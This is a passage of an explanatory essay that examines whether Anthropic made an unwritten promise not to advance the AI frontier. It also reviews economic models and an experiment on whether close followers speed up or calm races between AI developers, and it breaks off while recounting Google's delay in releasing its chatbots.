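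Branwen's recollection also has weaknesses as evidence. He published it more than sixteen months after the conversation, and only after Moskovitz had spoken. He wrote that he had formed the same impression "everyone else seems to have", and memories tend to shift toward what other people report. But he gave a date and many details, and he had no obvious reason to invent the account.

### The people who heard no promise

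Some Anthropic employees remember things differently. One researcher, who joined in 2023 but had moved in the same circles since before the company existed, said its strategy had always seemed less definite than a rule. He summarized it as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Before the Claude 3 launch, he had heard of the supposed commitment only once, from someone outside Anthropic who had heard it from another outsider. He thought an honest miscommunication had spread, changing as people passed it along.

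A critic replied that another employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before this researcher joined. The researcher had seen the employee's words and thought the critic was misdescribing them. The words remain private, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

Other employees conceded somewhat more at a social event. They said that avoiding frontier advances had never been an explicit commitment, but that it might have been something the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier, one of its "de facto strategic priorities at the time". This account fits the 2022 interview well. It also implies that the priorities later changed, which makes it harder to argue that the listeners simply imagined that Anthropic meant to stay behind the frontier.

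Anthropic's most direct denial came when someone asked whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. That person reported in 2024 that the company had said no and had added that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art when released. The report does not identify who at Anthropic replied. It covers only the policy at the time of the question, so it does not rule out an earlier policy that had lapsed.

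The same person pointed out that the Responsible Scaling Policy follows almost the opposite logic. Under the version then in force, Anthropic judged a model by the harm it could do and explicitly refused to use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for releasing one of its own. A company that waits for competitors to go first relies on that excuse. Some employees took the policy as the clarification critics wanted, because it limited scaling by safety measures alone. But a company can follow both rules, scaling only when it is safe and only up to the level of its rivals. One critic had read the policy that way, and complained that Anthropic had not announced in it that the earlier restraint was over.

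*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a short post on Anthropic's June 2024 launch, says that staying behind the frontier was definitely the company's attitude around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment", and accepts that Anthropic might reasonably not feel bound by it. It criticizes the company for still not having clarified its commitments three months after the confusion over Claude 3 became public.

One skeptic wrote that hardly any commercial organization of more than a few people could keep such a promise, so believing it had been naive. People who had followed Anthropic from the start replied that the promise had seemed less far-fetched before ChatGPT, when nobody was yet offering so much money to whoever came first. The skeptic's argument is good evidence that such a promise would not last, but it does little to show that nobody made one, since founders often make promises that their companies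 later find too expensive to keep.

### The pitch to investors

Anthropic's pitch to potential investors in 2023 sounded quite different. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, the company was seeking as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. In its slides for investors, Anthropic said it planned to build a "frontier model", with the working name Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and would require a billion dollars of spending over 18 months. In a passage that became notorious, it predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

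Some critics took this as proof that Amodei had lied to somebody. If he told investors that he was seeking an unbeatable lead and told Moskovitz that he would avoid a meaningful one, the two statements could hardly both be true.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks. The plan for Claude-Next compares a future model with the models of early 2023, so it does not imply a lead over the models rivals would have built 18 months later. The prediction for 2025 and 2026 is about training, while the private assurances were about release. Branwen saw no direct contradiction and described a market in which both could be true, where two companies stay at the top with one slightly ahead. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to challenge them, knowing that they could respond by cutting prices or releasing improvements they had held back. He compared this with Intel and AMD in computer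 chips. In such a market, Anthropic could remain second indefinitely without a third company being able to catch it.

Other participants found this strained. They argued that "anyone" would normally include OpenAI, and that investors would hardly put billions into a company that had secretly promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Branwen replied that investors had accepted stranger terms, apparently referring to OpenAI, which had advised its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

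Taken literally, then, the deck and the assurances are compatible, but only if Anthropic holds the best model, or something near it, while selling a weaker one. That reading makes the assurances worth much less, because Anthropic could still advance the frontier internally. A rival that saw the leaked slides would learn that Anthropic intended to be among the few companies left in the race, and a private promise about release dates would give that rival little reason to slow down.

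An investor who read the deck would also expect the company to compete for first place, while a donor who had spoken with Amodei would expect it to decline first place when offered. Amodei may have believed each message when he gave it. Branwen's conversation took place in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, and the deck dates from the rush that followed ChatGPT's release.

### From Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

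The early releases fit both versions of the promise. Branwen noted that Claude 1 and Claude 2 seemed to match what he had heard, since Claude 2 was still substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. For a long time, though, Claude 2 had a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in) than any other good model. Anthropic was therefore first to offer something useful, which a pledge based on general capability would not cover.

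These releases are not strong evidence of restraint, however, because a company unable to beat GPT-4 would have released much the same models as one that had decided not to. Claude 2 consistently came out below Claude 1 in a ranking based on users' votes, and one observer blamed a failure in how Anthropic had tuned the newer model. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is better evidence, because by its own account it had a model it could have released.

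Claude 3 Opus was the first release to test the promise. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that the new Claude 3 family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that Opus was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Its stated reason for pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities was its hypothesis that a company could best steer AI toward good outcomes from the frontier. It also planned frequent updates over the following months.

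The scores were less impressive than the wording. Anthropic's main table compared Opus mostly with the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old. The company acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. A reader who gathered the published results found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores. Opus scored 95.0% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 60.1% on MATH (harder mathematics) and 84.9% on HumanEval (programming).

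Outside tests gave conflicting results on whether Opus or GPT-4 Turbo was better. On 267 word-grouping puzzles from the *New York Times*, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. A researcher developing another benchmark found Opus very slightly ahead. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus answered about 50% correctly in the basic setting, compared with 65% to 75% for people with doctorates in the subject. GPT-4 Turbo had no published GPQA score, but the reader who had gathered the results expected Opus to lead. *Anthropic introduces Claude 3, a new trio of multimodal models* placed Opus among three widely available "GPT-4-class" families, along with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. On Epoch AI's index, Opus took the lead by less than the measurement error.

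People who used Claude 3 were more impressed. One participant had defended Anthropic by writing that the model did not substantially advance the frontier. After working with it for a full day, he reported that it was better than GPT-4 at programming and mathematical reasoning in ways the benchmarks had not shown, and concluded that it advanced the frontier "at least a little".

The best argument from Anthropic's defenders was that the gain was too small to count, but the company had advertised the gain and, in the reported reply, called it noticeable. Critics argued that either Opus outperformed its peers and Anthropic had done what it had led people to think it wouldn't do, or the announcement was misleading. Some defenders proposed ignoring the marketing, since every company exaggerates and technical staff often disagree with the advertisements. A critic replied that nobody can hold an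 organization to its commitments if its public statements don't count as evidence. Whatever the scores, the advertising also conflicted with the 2022 interview, in which Amodei said the company shouldn't build up excitement about the latest advances.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It was a mid-sized model, cheaper than Opus, and it solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal programming test, against 38% for Opus. If Opus had been at the frontier in March, the new model went considerably beyond it in one valuable skill. Yet Anthropic reported that the model had not reached a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), the point at which its risk policy required a full round of safety tests. One commenter could imagine Anthropic sincerely believing that it was keeping its commitment, "especially with a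 sprinkle of motivated reasoning", because each release only nudged the public frontier and nothing resembled the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise therefore depends on which promise it made:

| Possible promise | Claude 1 and 2 | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never train a model above the public frontier | Broken in 2022 | Probably broken | Probably broken |
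| Release only second-best models (Branwen) | Kept | Broken on Epoch's index, kept on tests that GPT-4 Turbo won | Probably broken |
| Do not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch (Moskovitz) | Kept | Kept if the gain must exceed measurement error, broken on Anthropic's reported view | Doubtful, especially in programming |
| Never be first at any important ability | Broken by Claude 2's context window | Probably broken in graduate-level science | Probably broken in programming |

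The row for Moskovitz's version matters most because several people recalled that wording, but its verdicts are also the least certain. Opus complied if the allowed margin is as wide as the error in the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then started from the level Opus had reached, so each launch could be a modest advance although the two together were not. Whether the launches did harm is a separate question. In an informal poll on an online forum where many of the critics wrote, most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI, though some of them still thought the release had broken a promise.

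### In first place

By 2026 Anthropic shared the lead with OpenAI, so it could hardly be described as following. In his 14-day promise that November, Amodei openly assumed that the company would advance the frontier.

Anthropic's leaders now cite competition as the reason for avoiding stricter promises. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan was defending the company's revised safety policy. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic had removed its promise to pause from that policy. A pledge not to advance the frontier is also a unilateral commitment, and Kaplan's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to one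 that was never written down.

Anthropic is now more careful with the commitments it writes down. *Voluntary commitments* distinguishes the framework Anthropic uses to comply with California's AI law from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary and which can go beyond what the law requires, so readers can tell which document has legal force. People who relied on the 2022 conversations had nothing comparable to consult.

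### Misunderstanding, change of mind or deceit

Critics and defenders have offered explanations ranging from an innocent mistake by the listeners to a lie by Amodei. Several could be partly true at once.

Some of the rumor comes from distortion in retelling. A qualifier such as "meaningfully" is easily lost, and Anthropic's admirers had reasons to hear what they hoped for. One defender argued that this community habitually treats statements of present intention as solemn vows. But Moskovitz and Branwen both spoke with Amodei himself. If they were mistaken, at least two people misunderstood him in direct conversation, and in the same direction.

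Loose wording is the explanation that best fits the public record. Amodei said "should" in 2022, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 about what it wished, aimed for and generally did. These statements all point toward restraint but don't commit the company to anything. Someone who talks this way in public probably does so in private too, and an investor who wants reassurance may take such statements as a policy.

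An unannounced change of mind explains the sequence of events. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 and released models weaker than GPT-4 in 2023, then claimed the lead in 2024. Amodei told Patel that the company had acted differently once the ecosystem changed, and employees described avoiding frontier advances as an earlier priority. One commenter, working only from public information, dated the change to between late 2022 and early 2023, perhaps after ChatGPT. That date is hard to square with the March 2023 statement, which still presented the decision to hold Claude back as an example of the company's approach. The change may have been gradual, without a specific decision to drop a rule.

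The main evidence for deliberate ambiguity is Anthropic's silence. Critics argue that Anthropic must have known what people believed and that it benefited from not correcting them, since engineers who worry about AI would rather work somewhere that isn't racing. The account of the researcher who had hardly heard the rumor is evidence against the claim that Anthropic must have known, but it doesn't excuse the company's later silence. The confusion was public from March 2024 on, a short statement would have ended it, and critics were still asking for one long afterwards. That silence shows that Anthropic was willing to tolerate the ambiguity, but not that Amodei had created it on purpose two years before.

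The charge of deception also requires that Amodei intended to push the frontier when he promised not to. The pitch deck is the strongest evidence of this, but it is compatible with the assurances and dates from after Branwen's conversation. One critic who had talked to more of the people involved offered to bet heavily that this was not an honest miscommunication, but whatever persuaded him is not public. In 2022, Anthropic had a better model than any available to the public and didn't release it, which is evidence against a secret plan to lead.

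Most likely, Amodei described a real strategy in terms that sounded firmer to some listeners than he intended, and the company dropped it when circumstances made it hard to maintain, without telling the people who had relied on it. Deliberate ambiguity is also possible, particularly after 2022, but there is little evidence of an outright lie. Even if the misunderstanding began honestly, Anthropic would still bear some responsibility for it. A company that raises large sums to build a technology it considers dangerous can reasonably be expected to find out what its backers think it has promised, and to correct them when they are wrong.

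### What a promise is worth when nobody wrote it down

Some people say they supported Anthropic, or took jobs there, because they thought it would not race. After the Claude 3 launch, one person who had reportedly been sharing technical ideas with the company said they would probably stop for a while.

How much Anthropic gained from the impression of restraint is harder to say. An early investor, who has also given heavily to AI safety, believes the founders would have raised just as much money without sympathetic backers like him, perhaps on better terms. He believes they chose such backers because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to shape their early strategy. He thinks pointing to these investors might have helped with the first recruits, but isn't sure. If he is right, the impression of restraint brought in goodwill and possibly staff, but made little difference to the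 company's finances.

An unwritten pledge can earn nearly as much trust as a written one from the people who hear it, but a company can break it with less risk of blame. Critics first have to prove that the company made a promise, then agree on its terms and show that a release violated them. In Anthropic's case, even people who knew the company well could not prove that it had made a promise. Employees could deny it in good faith, because most of them had not been in the conversations.

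One commenter advised reading any such statement by an AI company as a description of what it currently expects to want, unless it turns out to be hard or costly, and making an exception only where one can see how to sue the company or have a regulator fine it. Another proposed a promise that would have suited Anthropic's situation in 2022, in which the company states its policy, remains free to change it, and commits to telling everyone clearly when it does. Under such a promise, Anthropic could still have released Claude 3 Opus, but it would have had to say before the launch that it no longer intended to stay behind the frontier.

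## Whether a close follower calms the race or speeds it up: models and experiments

Suppose the leading AI developer wants to stop and study its newest model before training a better one. If it stopped, developer B would catch up in two months and developer C in three. Only B has promised never to pass the leader. Without that pledge, the leader could safely stop for two months. If it believes the pledge, it can stop for a third month, because B will catch up and then wait.

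If C were also two months behind, B's pledge would add nothing, because C would pass the leader after two months whatever B did. The leader has only as long as its closest unpledged rival needs to catch up. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level, with Moonshot more than four months behind. If the second of the top two had made a pledge that the leader believed, the leader would have gained more than three months, while a pledge from Moonshot would have gained it no time.

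The leader's doubt can cancel the benefit of B's promise entirely, even if B would keep it. Suppose the leader puts the chance that B keeps its word at 70%, values a month of study at 1, and would lose 5 if a rival passed it. Using the third month then gains 1 but carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the leader restarts after two months, as it would have without B's promise. It would use the third month only if it were more than 80% sure of B. If it would lose 20 by being passed, it would have to be more than 95% sure.

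Even a leader that trusts B completely may not use the extra month. B's pledge allows it to match the leader, so in the third month customers can choose between two equally good products. According to Axios, the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That pressure comes from the risk of losing sales as well as first place, and B's pledge doesn't cover sales.

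### How patent races depend on the gap

The example assumes that the leader wants to slow down. Economists have studied whether a close rival makes the leader hurry instead, mostly through patent races, in which the first company to make an invention takes the whole reward.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that a tiny head start can end a patent race. They assumed that the research would be profitable for one company working alone, but not for two if both kept going until one succeeded. If the follower has no way to get ahead, it quits at once. Both companies know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor, and that the follower will then have to give up, so the follower has no reason to spend money before then.

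A follower stays in the race if it might leapfrog the leader, either through a lucky early discovery or because the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay. To study such delays, Fudenberg and colleagues built a model in which each company chooses in every period to do nothing, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost. When the companies are level and not too far from the finish, both advance two steps per period. When the follower is two or more steps behind, it quits and the leader slows to one step per period.

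A gap of one step is less stable, because each company's best choice depends on guessing the other's. Suppose the patent is worth 20, the slow pace costs 1, the fast pace costs 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. In equilibrium, where neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone, the leader goes fast 70% of the time because the follower might go fast to catch up, although the follower does so only 20% of the time and otherwise quits. The follower earns something only if it goes fast while the leader goes slowly, in which case they tie and each has an even chance of the patent. That happens in 30% of the follower's attempts, so an attempt earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, which equals its cost.

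Other models with uncertain research also link effort to the gap. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that, in a two-stage race, both companies intensify their research if the follower catches up. By contrast, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would if it were alone, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

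In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues used data on actual industries and found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition in the product market increases. They argue that competition pushes evenly matched companies to innovate, because a better product puts them ahead of their rival, but discourages companies that are far behind, because catching up brings them less profit.

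These results suggest that a close follower makes the leader hurry if the follower has a real chance of getting ahead, and that a distant follower often does not. A believable pledge would make a close rival resemble a distant one, since the leader would no longer fear being passed. But in these patent races second place earns nothing, so a follower with no hope of winning drops out. AI developers can sell second-best models, so a developer that pledges to follow stays in the market, and the leader still has a reason to pull further ahead.

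A developer that promises to match every advance but never to exceed one could therefore speed up the leader. Each new AI model would put the leader ahead for only a few months, and the leader would then need another to regain its advantage. But fast matching also reduces what the leader earns from each model, which gives it less reason to build the next one. Which effect is stronger depends on how much customers will pay for a model that is ahead only briefly, and none of these models of competition was built to measure that.

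### Models in which speed costs safety

A patent race that goes too fast mostly wastes money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race in which going faster can also cause a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has four main quantities:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
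- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).
- The upper limit of capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

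Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with the leader at 1.4 and the follower at 1.0, and enmity is 1. To win, the follower must choose a safety level more than 0.4 below the leader's. If the leader chose 0.9, the follower could win with just under 0.5 and would have nearly an even chance of a working AI. Letting the leader win would be worth nothing to the follower, so it would compete. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.4, because the follower would then have to go below zero to win. In general, the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the leader's safety of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. If the follower's capability were 0.6, the gap would be 0.8 and the chance of disaster 20%. Halving the enmity instead would also lower the chance to 20%.

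If we add a third team with a capability of 0.8, and the team at 1.0 makes a pledge that the leader believes, the leader has to worry only about the third team, which is 0.6 behind. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. As in the example with months, the pledge is worth the distance between the closest rival and the next one.

The most surprising result concerns information. Putting two teams into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

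| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, a team that knows neither capability has no reason to cut corners. A small cut would make it slightly more likely to win, but the added risk of a disaster if it won would fully offset that gain. Once both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses complete safety only if its capability is at least 1 higher, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, its rival is close enough to threaten its lead, so it cuts its precautions. Knowing a rival's position does less harm when enmity is low. In the third row, it's safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own, because a leader that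 can see it is well ahead doesn't need to cut precautions in case its rival is close.

This is a problem for a pledge that outsiders can check, because the scores that reveal a breach also reveal how close the race is. In the patent race modeled by Fudenberg and colleagues, information has the opposite effect. A leader that quickly learns what its rival is doing can go slowly, because it has time to respond. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team decides only once, so it cannot use information to respond later. AI developers decide many times, but a training run takes months, so both results probably apply in part. A follower that has truly given up first place can publish its scores without much harm, because its closeness no longer threatens the leader. Scores for rivals that have made no such pledge are more likely to make the leader hurry.

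With µ = 2, enmity 1 and capabilities known to all, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. If the third team makes a believable pledge, the chance falls back to 42%, but no lower. In this model, a developer that joins the race in order to follow responsibly can at best undo the danger it added by joining. Any further benefit has to come from something the model leaves out, such as the developer's safety research.

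*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers can react to each other. A careful developer pays for safety in every round and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that is careless in every round faces the full chance of a setback, p. Some developers are always careful, some are always careless, and others start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Over time, developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

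If the race is short and the final prize is large, two thresholds for p, the probability that careless developers lose their winnings, determine the outcome. When everyone is careless, they finish s times as fast as when everyone is careful, but each keeps the winnings only with probability 1 − p. They are therefore collectively worse off if s(1 − p) < 1, which puts one threshold at p = 1 − 1/s.

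Whether carelessness spreads is a separate question. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and, on average, half of it against another careless one. A careful developer wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If both types are equally common, the careless type wins three times as much, before accounting for its speed (s) and its probability of a setback (p). Careful behavior therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

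At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would all do better if everyone were careful, but imitation makes everyone careless. With a 60% chance of a setback, for example, developers earn 0.6 times as much when all are careless as when all are careful, yet a careless developer in a mixed population still earns 1.8 times as much as a careful one. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that carelessness is better for the developers as a group and that regulation could do harm.

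Developers that copy their rivals do not change this outcome in a short race, because they are careful in the first round. A careless rival gets ahead, and matching it afterwards does not win back the lead. In a long race, where income from each round matters more than the final prize, careful strategies do much better. Copying then works better than unconditional care if careless behavior is hard to detect. A follower's promise to be as careful as its rivals is therefore more likely to influence them when they expect many more years of ordinary business than when they think a decisive prize is close.

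### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

Participants played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer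 a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and each player's chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (a standardized difference of 0.03). Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either. But people in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

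The result in the title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that people who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That ratio falls to about 1.3, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout.

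The evidence that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe is even weaker than the evidence that they copy unsafe behavior. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was estimated to go with more Unsafe choices, not fewer. In the simpler analysis that combines all cases, people who were ahead were no less likely to choose Unsafe.

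Fernández Domingos and Han list other limits. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show what people would have done without one. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Each choice depended on everything that had happened before, so these patterns may not be causal. The players were ordinary people in a short game and had no way to make promises.

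If people do copy unsafe behavior, a follower would calm the leader more by being careful than by staying behind. A non-advancement pledge doesn't guarantee that a developer will be careful, because it can cut its safety testing to keep up and still never go first.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

So far, "two months behind" has meant that a rival would need two months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. People more often mean that the rival is now at the level the leader reached two months ago. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that these two measures can differ greatly. Its model concerns two countries, but the reasoning also applies to companies.

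The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, at speed a, and it learns from the leader through published work, leaks and imitation, which economists call diffusion. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap, G, each month, so the follower's speed is

a + δG

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. As the gap closes, it has to rely on its own slower research. When its research speed is constant, it catches up after

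T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The ratio u compares the follower's gains from diffusion with its gains from its own research at the time the leader stopped. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch up. A follower equally far behind that has the leader's computing power and copies nothing needs only 4.4 months. It has more computing power than the leader had at the same level, so it makes the same progress faster than the leader did.

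This can reverse the example at the start of this section. Suppose B's models are two months behind the leader's and B gets 80% of its progress from diffusion, while C's models are three months behind and C relies entirely on its own research. By Gan's formula, if the leader stopped, B would need about four months to catch up and C would need three. C is the more urgent threat, and B's pledge is worth nothing even though B has the better model today. A developer that mostly copies may also find its pledge easy to keep, because it cannot go much faster than the leader.

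A leader that slows down without stopping can stay in front as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's scenario, that research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader stays in front if it spends a little under 1% of its computing power on making models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If it spends only 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. But if the gap shrinks during the slowdown, the leader has less time to stop later without losing its lead.

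That time shrinks even if both sides stop. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause had lasted, the faster a follower that secretly restarted would catch up. In Gan's scenario, catching up would take 12 months if the follower restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap never changed. He calculates that with his assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, both countries would want to maintain an agreement to pause for about 19 months. A pledge to stay a fixed time behind has the same weakness, because a three-month lag gives the leader less time to react as computing power grows.

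The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In Gan's simulation, two countries racing at full speed have an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. But if the leader limits only its own monthly risk, the chance rises to 97%. It then slows most when its models are already very capable, and the follower catches up while doing much less to make its own models safe.

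These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took several of the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower in his simulation races at full speed whatever the leader does, so the model can estimate how much time a leader has, but not whether a close follower would make the leader hurry.

### Whether a good example needs first place

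In most of these models, the better follower is one that stays well back or one that the leader trusts. Amodei argues for leading because he expects a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread by example, most strongly from the company in first place. The example also affects recruits, and sometimes customers and the press. He expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and public analyses of risk to improve oversight of the whole industry. He rejects the idea that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he concedes that a leader speeds up the field.

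In Gan's scenario, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap between the leader and its followers each month, so every advance by the leader makes its followers faster too. In the patent models, companies try hardest when they are almost level. Anthropic has shared first place with OpenAI in 2026, so it has a leader's influence but is also in the position where those models predict the most intense racing.

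Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one toward better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", and especially because a company can also set an example from second place. He also has a small doubt about the evidence from recruiting. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to show that they fit in, then repeat the praise to the companies they turn down. Those companies could overestimate how much recruits care about the practice, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

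Most of the mechanism Amodei describes doesn't seem to require first place. Other companies can use a published safety technique if it works on their models, whoever invented it. Recruits may choose an employer for its conduct even if its model is slightly weaker. Customers are probably the exception, since many want the best product. Anthropic's history also supports Mowshowitz. It adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4, and other frontier developers later adopted policies with a similar structure. Governments were also pressing for such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit, but it set an example without having the best model. Amodei doesn't estimate how much influence first place adds.

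*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a 2026 online post, doubts that Anthropic can get far enough ahead of its many competitors to use the lead for safety work, as some people hope a careful developer could. The post accepts that Anthropic may not be making powerful AI arrive any sooner, since several other organizations would race each other anyway. If so, leading would be less harmful, but the leader would also have little time for safety work.

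Trying to lead may also provoke rivals that were not racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this argument about countries in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against starting a race by acting as if one were already under way.

A close rival can do harm even if it never causes an earlier launch. *was releasing claude 3 net negative*, a forum post about Anthropic's 2024 release, says that Claude 3 is unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner, but that OpenAI might still invest less in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) than it would have with a larger lead. OpenAI would then be like the leader that can stop for only two months. If it trusted Anthropic not to pass it, and no one else were close, it could spend longer on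 alignment.

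## What rivals did when one developer held back

Since 2021, leading AI developers have several times chosen to hold back the release or training of a model. None did so under a formal pledge to follow, but their competitors faced the same choice they would face under such a pledge, whether to slow down too or take advantage of the opportunity.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot long before ChatGPT was released. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered neither as a product. From August 2022 the public could try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations. Google did not open a chatbot to general use until March 2023, 22 months after it demonstrated LaMDA.

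Concern about harm was only part of the reason Google held back. It also had a reputation for reliable answers and a very profitable search business to protect, and chatbots state falsehoods confidently. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google was moving more conservatively than a small start-up would because it had more reputation to lose.

Google lost staff over the delay before it lost anything else. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on its chatbots and wanted to release one, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 that year, 18 months after the LaMDA demonstration. Outsiders had never been able to test LaMDA properly, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had only just reached Google's level or had reached it some time earlier.

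OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, took advantage of the opening. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google's managers had already declared a "code red", and they announced a chatbot called Bard that same week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after reporters found a factual error in Bard's advertising. In April Google merged its two main AI research groups. It later paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back.

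Google's caution probably delayed the public race over chatbots by a year or more. It did not make the race less intense once it began, because Google then had to catch up in a market it might have led.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

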